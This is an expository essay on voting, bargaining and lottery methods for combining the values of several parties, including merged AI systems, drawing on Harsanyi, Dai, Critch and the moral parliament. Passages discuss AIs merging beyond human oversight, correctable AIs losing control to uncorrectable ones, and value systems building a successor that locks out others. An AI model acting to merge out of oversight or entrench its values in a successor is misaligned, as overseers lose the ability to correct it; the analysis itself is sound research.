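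Which methods produce more overall welfare depends heavily on what the voters want. When each voter's utility for each option was an independent random number, the proportional methods did better on a measure that penalizes inequality. In that case, every voter values a lottery over many options at around 0.5, while any single option is very good for some voters and very bad for others. When voters and options were points in a space, the majority methods usually did better, because they tended to pick a central option that most voters preferred to a lottery.

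In more than three quarters of the simulated decisions, the utility gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the average utility lost by switching to MaxParC. Heitzig and colleagues take this as a sign that fairness requires only a small loss of utility compared with the inequality that majority rule causes. But they measure inequality before the draw, when a lottery can give everyone similar prospects, and after the draw the losers may be as badly off as an outvoted minority.

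That matters less if a group decides often, and Heitzig and colleagues propose their methods for frequent decisions that are not momentous. They note that few people would choose a government by flipping a coin. They also say the list must exclude options that violate basic rights, because a stubborn group always keeps some chance of getting its way. A permanent objective for a powerful AI would be a single, momentous decision, so these methods would suit it best when the parties had a compromise that all of them would support. Without such a compromise, parties dividing something such as a budget can use the same formulas to set shares instead of probabilities.

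### Would people choose such a method?

Heitzig and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 616 paid participants. In each round, a group of five chose between five ways of dividing points worth one cent each. Three of the five would gain most from a "majority" option, while a "full compromise" option divided the points more equally. The participants played eight rounds under plurality rule and eight under MaxParC, with new groups each time, and then chose which method to use for two more rounds.

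About 32% chose MaxParC, compared with the 44.8% predicted from rational self-interest. More than 68% agreed that it was fair. Average earnings were similar, at 35.5 points a round under MaxParC and 36.3 under plurality. People were more likely to choose plurality if they found MaxParC difficult, if their interests often matched the majority's, or if they had earned more under plurality. Participants who disliked risk were more likely to choose MaxParC, contrary to what Heitzig and colleagues had expected. These participants also tended to give the full compromise a high rating, which makes a random draw less likely.

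The experiment provides little evidence about how well groups of people would use the method, because computer players filled empty places in about half the rounds and always played the equilibrium strategy. The participants also had only 45 seconds for each decision. But the result for people in the majority matches the theory. Anyone who knows they will win a majority vote has a reason to oppose a method that shares power, so parties may find it easier to adopt such a method before they know who is in the majority.

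### When the value of the compromise is private

The equilibrium results for these methods assume that the parties know each other's preferences. In Börgers and Postl's restaurant example, the partners know each other's rankings but not each other's utility for the English restaurant, which is *t*₁ for her and *t*₂ for him. As before, total utility is highest if they go there whenever *t*₁ + *t*₂ is more than 1.

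To keep the partners honest, a rule has to lower a partner's chance of getting their favourite whenever that partner raises the chance of the English restaurant. Suppose that when the English restaurant loses, her favourite wins with probability 1 − *t*₂ and his with probability 1 − *t*₁. She then compares *t*₁ with 1 − *t*₂, so she wants the English restaurant exactly when the two utilities add up to more than 1. The same is true of him, so neither has a reason to lie.

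These probabilities can add up to more than 100%. If both partners value the English restaurant at 0.3, each favourite would need a 70% chance, which adds up to 140%. Börgers and Postl prove that any other honest rule that always maximized total value would need the same average probabilities, so no such rule can exist.

If one partner's utility counts for more than the other's, the rule that gives the highest weighted total never chooses the less important partner's favourite. So that partner has nothing to lose by claiming to love the English restaurant, and will always do so.

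To find the best honest rules, Börgers and Postl allowed each partner 80 possible utilities and had a computer search for the probabilities that gave the highest average total. With equal weights and all utilities equally likely, the best rule is almost identical to the ideal one. It chooses the English restaurant when the utilities add up to more than 1, except when one partner values it at less than about 0.08. This rule loses about 0.015% of the total utility. Across the 100 patterns of utilities they tried, the loss stayed below 0.025% with equal weights, but it reached about 5% with unequal weights.

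A simplified version with a cut-off at 0.087 shows how the rule discourages exaggeration. A partner who claims to value the English restaurant at less than 0.087 never has to go there, but gets their own favourite only 42% of the time on average, less often than with a coin flip. A partner who really dislikes the English restaurant would therefore rather toss a coin than take part.

If the partners can insist on the coin flip, the rule must give each of them at least 0.5 on average, whatever their utility for the English restaurant. The best such rule chooses the English restaurant only if their utilities for it add up to more than 1.25, and loses about 2.2% of the total. Under the two-ballot method, each partner would accept the English restaurant if it was worth more than 0.5 to them, without needing to know anything about the other. The table shows how much of the possible improvement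 over a coin flip each rule achieves when all utilities are equally likely.

| Rule | When it chooses the English restaurant | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Never | 0% |
| Two-ballot method | Both utilities are above 0.5 | 75% |
| Best honest rule if either partner can insist on the coin flip | The utilities total more than 1.25 | 84% |
| Best honest rule if they can't | The utilities total more than 1, and neither is very low | 99.9% |
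| Rule that already knows the utilities | The utilities total more than 1 | 100% |

The two-ballot method does well for something so simple. It fails mainly when one partner would gain a lot from the English restaurant and the other would lose a little, for example when their utilities for it are 0.9 and 0.4.

The designer of the best honest rules must know how likely each utility is, and two AI systems negotiating a merger might have no reliable way to estimate that. Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, avoid assumptions about what voters know of each other. They show that a designer can still improve on random dictatorship for everyone by choosing rules under which a voter's best vote may depend on their beliefs about the others.

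### Offers and counteroffers

Two parties that know each other's preferences can also reach a compromise without a random fallback, using Echenique and Núñez's multimatum. The first party offers a set of options, and the second either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first must pick.

If the second party replies with its own set and wants the first party to pick a particular option from it, it has to fill the rest of the set with options the first party likes no better. Because of the size requirement, a larger first offer means the second party needs more of these options, so the one it is aiming for has to rank higher for the first party. This gives the first party a reason to make a large offer. But the first party also wants the second party to pick a particular option from that offer, so it has to fill the rest with options the second party likes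 no better, and a larger offer needs more of them. The two effects balance when both parties consider the chosen option at least as good as the same share of all the options.

Echenique and Núñez define a compromise as an option that maximizes the lower of the two parties' shares. They prove that if both parties look ahead correctly, the multimatum always leads to a compromise, and that if there are several, it can lead to any of them. The proof assumes that the options vary continuously, that each party is indifferent between very few of them, and that at the compromise each party could still do better with some small change.

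The options can themselves be lotteries. If both partners value the English restaurant at 0.8, the multimatum sends them there for certain. If both value it at 0.2, the multimatum gives them an even chance of the Italian or the Chinese. A good compromise rule should produce both of these results.

It is less convincing when their utilities differ. Suppose she values the English restaurant at 0.4 and he values it at 0.1. The restaurant then has no chance of winning, because both could do better with a lottery between their favourites, but it still affects their odds, since lotteries that include it count towards the size of each set. Her favourite gets a 55% chance and his gets 45%. He would have preferred a coin flip, so the result is not a compromise option as defined earlier.

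The multimatum also works for only two parties. Echenique and Núñez think it would be difficult to extend to more, because the procedure depends on one party answering the other. Using it in pairs would not treat three parties equally. If parties 1 and 2 reached a compromise first and then negotiated with party 3 as a single party, party 3 would have as much power as the other two combined.

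## Merging AI systems: weighted sums and coin flips

Two AI systems that merge may not need a vote or a series of offers, because they could build a third AI with a *weighted-sum objective*, as Dai proposed in July 2008. This objective is a single utility function that multiplies each party's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results. It works well in the running example. With equal weights, D totals 3*d* and each of the other options totals 1.1, so the merged AI chooses D whenever *d* is above 0.367, which is also when D is a compromise option.

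Within two months, Dai found cases in which two rational AIs would refuse to merge into a single AI with an objective of this kind, even though a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to show that a merged AI should always have one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem assumes that each party ranks gambles by their average utility, and that the group does too. In a merger, the group's ranking is the merged AI's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms that lead to such a ranking:

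- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: a gamble that matches or beats a second one also matches or beats everything that the second one matches or beats.
- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of some other gamble into two gambles leaves their order unchanged.
- *Continuity*: if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.

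A further assumption, *ex-ante Pareto*, connects the merged AI's preferences to those of the parties. If every party considers one gamble at least as good as another, the merged AI must too. If, in addition, at least one party considers it better, the merged AI must also consider it better.

Under these assumptions, the merged AI ranks everything by *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …, where *u*₁, *u*₂, … are the parties' utilities and *w*₁, *w*₂, … are some positive weights.

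Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example. Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they want, and the other person gets a coconut. Each has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want in either gamble, so neither prefers one gamble to the other. By ex-ante Pareto, the two gambles are equally good for the group.

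Let the group's utility be 0 when both get coconuts. The first gamble is worth half the value of pleasing both people. The second is worth half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Pleasing both must therefore be worth as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group must rank gambles as she does, so the value of pleasing her is her own utility times a fixed weight. The same is true of Bob.

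*Coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal for an AI that acts on what humankind would want if it were wiser, would also need a way to combine utilities. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead such an AI to make a choice that is bad for everyone. For example, an AI that judges each outcome by the utility of the worst-off party would choose D in the running example at *d* = 0.2, because A, B and C each leave somebody with 0. Yet all three parties would prefer an equal draw between A, B and C.

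A merged utility function that violates ex-ante Pareto only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if violations of the Pareto conditions stay within a given limit, the function's distance from some weighted sum is at most half that limit.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add further axioms to determine them. In both of their solutions, each party's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0, and the merged AI adds up the scores. In one solution, the best and worst come from the options actually available, and in the other they come from every option possible in that kind of situation. This choice matters in Dai's example.

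### Paperclips or staples

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a destructive war or by taking half the universe each.

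Suppose a merged AI would have a 95% chance of reaching the 60% target if it tried to make paperclips, and a 90% chance if it tried to make staples. The table shows what each plan is worth to the two AIs, and to the merged AI under each of two sets of weights.

| Plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum, weights 0.486 and 0.514 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.462 |
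| Make staples | 0 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.462 |
| Half of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin between paperclips and staples | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.463 | 0.462 |

With equal weights, the merged AI makes paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and has no reason to join. It might well accept a coin flip, but an AI that maximizes the equal-weight sum would never flip a coin, because making paperclips scores higher.

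Changing the weights does not solve the problem. The merged AI makes paperclips if the weight on paperclips is above 18/37 (about 0.486) and staples if it is below. At exactly 18/37, the two plans and every lottery between them tie, so the merged AI could flip a coin, but it could equally well make paperclips without flipping. If the chance of success with paperclips then rose from 95% to 95.1%, the tie would break and the merged AI would choose paperclips.

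A graph with the paperclip AI's utility on one axis and the staple AI's on the other shows why. The *efficient frontier* consists of the points from which neither AI can gain without the other losing. Here it is a straight line from (0.95, 0) to (0, 0.90), and each point between the ends represents a coin flip with a different bias. A weighted sum is either highest at one end or the same all along the line. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that every efficient plan maximizes some weighted sum, so the coin flip does not contradict Harsanyi's theorem. But when the frontier has a straight stretch, no choice of weights can single out a point between its ends.

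Peitler and Schlag's two solutions illustrate this. If the scale covers everything possible, including certain success, the weights are equal and the staple AI gets nothing. If it covers only the available plans, 0.95 counts as 1 for the paperclip AI and 0.90 counts as 1 for the staple AI. The resulting weights make the plans tie, which seems fair to both AIs but still gives the merged AI no reason to flip a coin.

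Dai thought the staple AI should insist on a chance of success close to 50%. That is reasonable if the two AIs are about equally powerful, but in general the minimum each should accept depends on its chance of success without a merger. Suppose a war would give the paperclip AI a 60% chance of reaching its target and the staple AI a 20% chance. The paperclip AI would then reject a fair coin, which gives it only a 47.5% chance. Both would accept any coin that chose paperclips between about 63% and 78% of the time, and they would have to bargain over the exact figure.

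### Flip the coin, then build the AI

The AIs can avoid the problem by flipping the coin before they build a maximizer. They agree on the odds, move their resources to a site both can monitor, and flip a coin both trust. They then build an ordinary maximizer of the winner's utility function and shut themselves down. With equal odds, this is the random-dictator rule for two parties.

A trustworthy coin flip is not hard to arrange. Each AI could secretly give the machine at the site a 0 or 1, and paperclips would win if the numbers matched. An AI that chose its number at random would know the flip was fair, whatever the other AI did.

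It is harder to make sure that the machine does what the AIs agreed. In Dai's original proposal for mergers, each AI would only have to check the new AI's objective while they built it. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that future AIs may not have explicit utility functions, and that reading each other's code may be no more useful than people reading each other's brain scans. This objection is stronger against weighted sums than against coin flips. The AIs can't add up utility functions that nobody can write down, but the loser of a coin flip can hand over its resources and let the winner carry on as it is. The loser doesn't need to understand the winner's goals, because it expects nothing from them.

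*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that a correctable AI, one that lets people shut it down or change it, seemingly can't merge with an AI that doesn't. A coin flip would not help, because the correctable AI would risk everything it controls, and its human overseers would lose control if it lost the flip. Developers who keep their AIs correctable might therefore leave them at a disadvantage against AIs that are free to merge.

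Drawing a single winner also passes over a good compromise, such as D at *d* = 0.8. The parties could instead draw the weights at random and build an AI that maximizes the resulting sum. Suppose they give one party, drawn at random, a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. If they draw party 1, A scores 0.525 and D scores *d*. Whichever party they draw, the AI chooses D when *d* = 0.8 and the drawn party's favourite when *d* = 0.2. Each of these is the better result for all three parties.

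When *d* is between 0.367 and 0.525, this draw still doesn't select D, even though everyone would prefer it. This range is narrower when the weights are closer to equal. With weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the AI chooses D whenever *d* is above 0.373, and the draw does little more than break ties.

But the parties have to know which weights produce ties. In Dai's example, drawing the weight on paperclips from 0.49 and 0.51 would lead to paperclips every time, because both numbers are above 0.486. Drawing it from 0.45 and 0.55 would work like a fair coin. To find the ties, the parties need to know each other's utilities and how likely each plan is to succeed. Because the AI also uses the reported utilities, the parties may gain by lying about them. They can't gain by lying if the draw picks a party and adopts its favourite.

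### Fair chances and second flips

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem on similar grounds in 1967. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people. It can give the good to the first person or flip a coin to decide. If it is indifferent about who gets the good, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between these policies too. But many people think the coin flip is better, because it gives both people a fair chance.

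Harsanyi defended the axiom. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he argued that the standard axioms of rationality are inescapable for policy decisions. He had already addressed coin flips in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), a reply to critics. According to Epstein and Segal, he denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He added that even if they did, an official lottery would be unnecessary, because people's circumstances already depend on "the great biological lottery produced by nature". For example, few people think it would be morally better to reassign everyone's genes at random.

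This reply has some force in Dai's example if the AIs merge before they know which product is easier to make. Suppose they know that one product will have a 95% chance of success and the other 90%, and that each is equally likely to be the easier one. A merged AI with equal weights would make whichever turned out to be easier, giving each party a 47.5% chance of getting its product. A fair coin flip would also give the parties equal chances, but only 46.25% each, because the coin sometimes picks the harder product.

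Once the AIs know that paperclips are easier to make, however, the staple AI has already lost by chance. A philosopher might say that it had its chance, but it can still refuse to merge. Diamond's argument depends on the view that fair chances matter morally, which Harsanyi could reject, whereas Dai's depends only on what each AI would accept.

Epstein and Segal agree with Diamond and work out what objective a group could have if it valued fair chances. They replace independence for the group with two conditions on gambles the group considers equally good. First, a one-third to two-thirds mixture of two such gambles must be as good as the reverse mixture, and likewise for any other odds. Second, if the parties disagree about which gamble is better, an even coin flip between them must be better than either. Together with continuity and the Pareto condition, these conditions require the group's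 objective to be a quadratic function of the parties' average utilities.

One such function for two parties is the product of their average utilities, which the Nash lottery also maximizes. In Dai's example, a coin with a probability *p* of paperclips gives a product of 0.95*p* × 0.90(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.5, so a merged AI with this objective would prefer to flip a fair coin.

If the coin lands on paperclips, the merged AI can either make paperclips, for which the product is 0, or flip again, for which it is about 0.21. So it flips again, and would keep flipping forever without making anything. Someone who charged a small fee for each flip could take everything it owned.

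Epstein and Segal reply that the first flip should count. Both parties had an equal chance of winning it, so the loser no longer has an equal claim. In their model, the group's objective changes after the flip to account for what each party might have won, so the group still wants to carry out its original plan. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that agents can give up independence without becoming irrational or open to exploitation. That seems right for an agent that remembers and sticks to its earlier plans, but an agent that judged every choice afresh would be exploitable.

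Building the AI after the flip is a simpler solution, because a plain paperclip maximizer has no reason to flip again. The losing AI does, since another flip would raise its chance of success from 0 to 45%, and even a war might be better for it than losing. The parties therefore have to hand over their power before the flip, because a promise to do so afterwards would be useless unless somebody could enforce it.

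Dai concluded from the example that we shouldn't expect AIs to follow standard decision theory, which was designed for individuals and seems inadequate for agents that represent groups. But the AI that exists after a coin-flip merger is rational in the standard sense, so the example gives little reason to expect strange behaviour from merged AIs. The two original AIs, considered as a single agent choosing a design, do still prefer a gamble to both of its possible results, which violates standard theory.

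The remaining problem matters more for an AI meant to serve a whole group for a long time, because its designers may not want it to adopt one member's values permanently. To give people fair chances in each new decision, it will need something like Epstein and Segal's objective and a record of who has already had a chance.

### Dividing instead of drawing

The coin flip is attractive in Dai's example only because half the universe is worthless to both AIs. If each needed only 40% of the universe, they could both succeed by dividing it. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that has to share out a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Splitting the cake evenly gives each of them 20, while a fair coin flip for the whole cake gives each only 15 on average.

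For two parties like these, an even split is better than a fair coin flip if half the resource is worth more than half as much as all of it, and worse if it is worth less than that. If it is worth exactly half as much, both parties are indifferent.

A weighted sum works well for the cake because the robot splits it with any weight on Alice between 1/3 and 2/3, so the owners don't have to agree on the exact weights. But if half a cake were worth 15, the frontier would be a straight line again, and a robot with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would give Alice the whole cake. Two AIs that both want as much as possible could agree to divide the universe, build a merged AI with roughly equal weights, and find that it gave everything to one of them. They would do better to write the division into the agreement.

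Critch suggests making small changes to the parties' utility functions so that the frontier is curved. If the robot counted half a cake as 15.1 instead of 15, it would split the cake for any weight on Alice between about 0.497 and 0.503. A small change helps only if the weights are already nearly right. It would do almost nothing in Dai's example, where the even split is worth 0 and would have to be worth about 0.46 to each AI before it could maximize any weighted sum.

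Some mergers may call for both methods. Epstein and Segal describe two people with one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to share. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. If the group maximizes the product of average utilities, the best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. This plan is worth an average of 7 to each person.

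This plan also has to be binding. Suppose person 1 wins the health. Splitting the money as planned gives the two people 12 and 2, a product of 24. Giving both units to person 2 gives them 10 and 3, a product of 30, so a group that recalculated at this point would break the agreement. Under Epstein and Segal's revised objective, *u*₁*u*₂ + 12*u*₁ + 2*u*₂, the original plan scores 172 and breaking it scores 156. The extra terms compensate for person 1's earlier risk of losing.

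### Parties with different beliefs

Everything so far assumes the parties agree about the odds, but in Dai's other example they don't. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started from different assumptions.

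If they stay separate, each tries its own combination and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, that AI gives each combination a 45% chance. An attempt is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged AI leaves the safe alone. Each of the original AIs expects to do worse by merging, so they refuse.

The merged AI's decision may still be the wiser one. Like the two duellists who each expect to win, the two AIs both prefer to go ahead only because they hold beliefs that can't both be true, so at least one of them is badly overconfident. If the averaged beliefs are correct, trying both combinations spends $2, which would be worth 4 elsewhere, on a 90% chance of something worth 3. But a merger needs the consent of both AIs with the beliefs they have now, and each thinks the other is mistaken.

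This conflict also arises in cases other than the safe. According to Peitler and Schlag, the economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that when people differ in both their beliefs and their values, a group can't in general respect all their unanimous preferences and also maximize average utility with a single set of beliefs.

Critch drops the assumption that the owners share one set of beliefs. In his version of the cake example, Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. They can program the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights can't give both owners an expected 27, because it either splits the cake or favours the same person whatever the colour.

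Critch proves that an AI following an efficient joint plan must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the AI has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and the cake looks red, which Alice gave a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

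If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, Alice would have ended up with 60% of the weight and the robot would have split the cake. They would also have wanted this, because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them. When the parties share beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

In the safe example, the rule lets the merged AI try both combinations, because it judges each attempt by the beliefs of the party that suggested it. If one combination opens the lock, the weight of the party that predicted it grows at least ninefold relative to the other party's.

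A bet can also replace the coin in the paperclip example. If the two AIs disagreed about some future observation as strongly as Alice and Bob do about the colour of the cake, they could use it to decide between paperclips and staples. The paperclip AI would expect 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and the staple AI 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. Both figures are far higher than with the coin, although the AIs can't both be right that they have a 90% chance of winning the bet.

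These results assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch considers this unrealistic when one party knows that the other has seen something it hasn't, because it should then learn from the other's opinion. If each AI at the safe thought the other equally reliable, hearing the other's combination should make it much less sure of its own. Neither would then want to pay for an attempt, and the disagreement would no longer prevent a merger. Critch also notes that parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs, a problem he leaves open.

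In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake, where an agent moves across a grid towards one of two goals. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing because of the ice. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second party had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold.

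In a world with slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it. Under this rule, a party that is completely certain of something and turns out to be wrong loses all its influence, however small the matter. Parties might therefore want to limit how far a single observation can shift the weights, though this would rule out some bets they would all like to make.

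Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party expected at each step. In the world without slips, the second party thought it had a good chance until the agent changed direction, when its expectations dropped sharply. The researchers warn that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Before the AI makes its first observation, the parties to such a merger therefore need to give up the power to withdraw.

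## Bargaining with a random dictator as the fallback

When two AI systems merge by coin flip, the loser gets nothing, even if both would have preferred to share. They could instead bargain first and flip the coin only if the talks fail. In 2010 Dai suggested doing this with the values of a group of people. The designers would build one AI for each person, give it that person's utility function, and set a date on which they would pick one of the AIs at random and let it take over the universe. Until then the AIs could negotiate, and the designers would help them enforce any agreement.

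In the running example at *d* = 0.8, each AI expects 0.367 from the draw, so all three gain by each promising to bring about D if it wins. Heitzig and Simmons's two-ballot method has the same fallback. Dai wanted to avoid comparing one person's utility with another's, and here each AI only has to judge whether a deal is better for its own person than the draw. Since everyone has the same chance in the draw, Dai had little doubt that the scheme was fair.

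### Exaggerated demands

One reader objected that people would build AIs that asked for too much. Someone whose ideal amount of some good is 6 could program an AI to want 12, and the AI would settle for 6 in return for concessions on something else.

How much a party could gain this way depends on where bargaining ends, which is usually predicted with the *Nash bargaining solution*. This is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. If the three AIs have honest utilities at *d* = 0.8, the solution is D for certain. If party 1 instead builds an AI that values D at 0, the solution is a lottery with a 43% chance of A and a 57% chance of D. By party 1's real values, that lottery is worth 0.89 instead of 0.8, while party 2 gets 0.45 and party 3 gets 0.50. But the parties face another prisoner's dilemma, because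 if all three do this, no AI will accept D and everyone gets 0.367.

Dai replied that bargaining theorists already know this problem, and that AIs will have to solve it anyway if they are going to negotiate with each other. But here the AI really wants what its owner programmed it to want, so the other AIs could read its code and find no sign of bluffing. The designers would have to take the utility functions directly from people's brains, and even then people might change their preferences beforehand.

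Another reader asked why anyone would let many powerful AIs bargain unsupervised when a supervising program could host the talks and keep them from fighting. Dai had something like that program in mind. A third reader argued that directly calculating the best way to merge the values should do at least as well as any real negotiation, however "best" is defined, so the negotiators need not exist.

### The moral parliament

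The best-known proposal of this kind uses imaginary negotiators. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described a *parliamentary model* he was developing with Ord for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Suppose someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the theory that only total happiness matters. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues to get their way on one. The person might then live selfishly but donate some income to research on preventing human extinction.

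Newberry and Ord specified *proportional-chances voting* as the voting rule. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This final step is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random, as under the random-dictator rule, but Newberry and Ord avoid the word "dictator" because the ballot may already reflect a bargain.

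As under the two-ballot method, a majority can't make its victory certain, so it has a reason to bargain with minorities. Suppose 90 delegates want A and 10 want B, and each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. Without a deal, the larger group expects 0.9 and the smaller one 0.1. Both gain by voting for a compromise that they each value at 0.95. If they each value it at only 0.85, the larger group will refuse, so a small minority gets a full compromise only when the majority likes it almost as much as its own favourite.

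Newberry and Ord apply the rule to Kira's dinner. Her parliament has 100 delegates: 40 for the theory that only human welfare counts, 30 for the theory that pigs' welfare also counts, 10 for the theory that all animals' welfare counts, and 20 for the ban on pork. They think the parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

That seems doubtful if dinner is the only decision. The curry is the worst of the three dishes for Kira's own welfare, so the 40 human-welfare delegates rank it last. They lose by voting for it, however small the difference between the dishes is on their theory, and nobody can offer them anything in return. The linguine is a likelier compromise. If the 20 anti-pork delegates would otherwise split evenly between linguine and curry, the vote would be 40 for the pie, 40 for the linguine and 20 for the curry. If the 20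 offer to all vote for linguine in exchange for the 40 giving up the pie, the 40 gain from the deal as long as they value the linguine above 0.8, on a scale where the pie is worth 1 to them and the curry 0.

The curry becomes a plausible outcome when the parliament also has other decisions to make. The 40 could then concede the choice of dinner in exchange for votes on a matter they consider more important, such as Kira's choice of job. The outcome therefore depends on how much is at stake for each theory, but only relative to what is at stake for that theory in other decisions.

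### Delegates who expect a lottery

With proportional chances, an option that nearly everybody opposes would sometimes win. Bostrom avoided this with what he called "an extra trick", which Newberry and Ord kept. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins.

Delegates who believe in the lottery become careless about the count. In Kira's parliament, the 60 delegates who oppose pork think the pie has a 40% chance however they divide their votes. Twenty of them are indifferent between linguine and curry, so they have no reason to coordinate. If there is no deal and fewer than ten of these 20 vote for linguine, the pie wins with 40 votes, even though theories with a combined probability of 60% forbid it. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion from 2014, includes this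 type of objection. One participant suggested replacing the final plurality count with another method, such as approval voting or a series of eliminations.

The trick also depends on the delegates never finding out that the option with the most votes wins if bargaining fails. Suppose 51 delegates want A and 49 want B, and both groups value their own favourite at 1, a compromise at 0.9 and the other's favourite at 0. If the 51 expect a lottery, failure is worth 0.51 to them and they accept the compromise. If they know that the most votes win, failure is worth 1 and they refuse. If they think there is a probability *q* that the count will decide, failure is worth 0.51 + 0.49*q*, so they refuse once *q* is above about 80%. If the compromise is worth only 0.6, they refuse even when *q* is 19%.

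Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would eventually see through the deception, but they point out that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. That is fair for Kira, whose delegates exist only in a thought experiment. It would not work for real AI systems like Dai's, which could read about the design or infer it from earlier votes. Those systems would need an actual lottery, with a real chance of a bad result.

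A designer could also avoid the deception by calculating which deal the parties would reach if a lottery were the fallback, then carrying out that deal. But a majority that understood the design would know it could do better under an ordinary vote, so it would have a reason to oppose the design before anyone built it.

The 2014 discussion raised a related danger for AI systems that improve themselves. Participants in two workshops had considered an AI whose values came from several value systems that vote, and that was about to build a more powerful successor. A majority of the value systems could vote for a successor that left out the others. The workshops produced no voting method that reliably prevented this. One participant replied that, under a lottery, all the value systems would want to promise in advance not to vote for such a successor, because none could be sure of being on the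 winning side. But the same participant doubted that all of them would make the promise, since some might prefer to lock out their opponents first.

### Separate decisions or one big one

Newberry and Ord's main objection to their own proposal is that the parliament can make inconsistent choices. If three equally probable theories have the circular rankings from the running example, with D removed, a parliament that considers two options at a time will cycle through the options.

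Deciding each matter separately can also miss opportunities to trade. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses a case from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She considers two moral theories equally likely. According to the first, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and spending the money on extinction risk is much better than giving it to the homeless. According to the second, giving the money to the homeless is slightly better, and not killing is much better.

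Suppose an outcome is worth 10 points to a theory if it prevails on its important issue, plus 1 point if it prevails on its minor one. If Jenny settles each issue by a separate coin flip, the expected value for each theory is 5.5. If the delegates can bargain over both issues together, each concedes its minor issue. Jenny then lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, and each theory gets 10.

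The parliament misses fewer such trades when it bargains over a larger bundle of decisions. Putting every decision of a lifetime in one bundle would also remove the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the answer. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest bundling whatever plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her issues at once, so the theories should bargain over both. An AI that will settle the whole future may be unable to avoid the single large decision, since its first choice could be which successor to build.

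### A market instead of a parliament

Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a more precise theory of what the delegates would agree to, called the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to its probability. Its representative can spend that share as it likes or make contracts with the other representatives. The disagreement point is the outcome if they make no contracts and each spends its own share.

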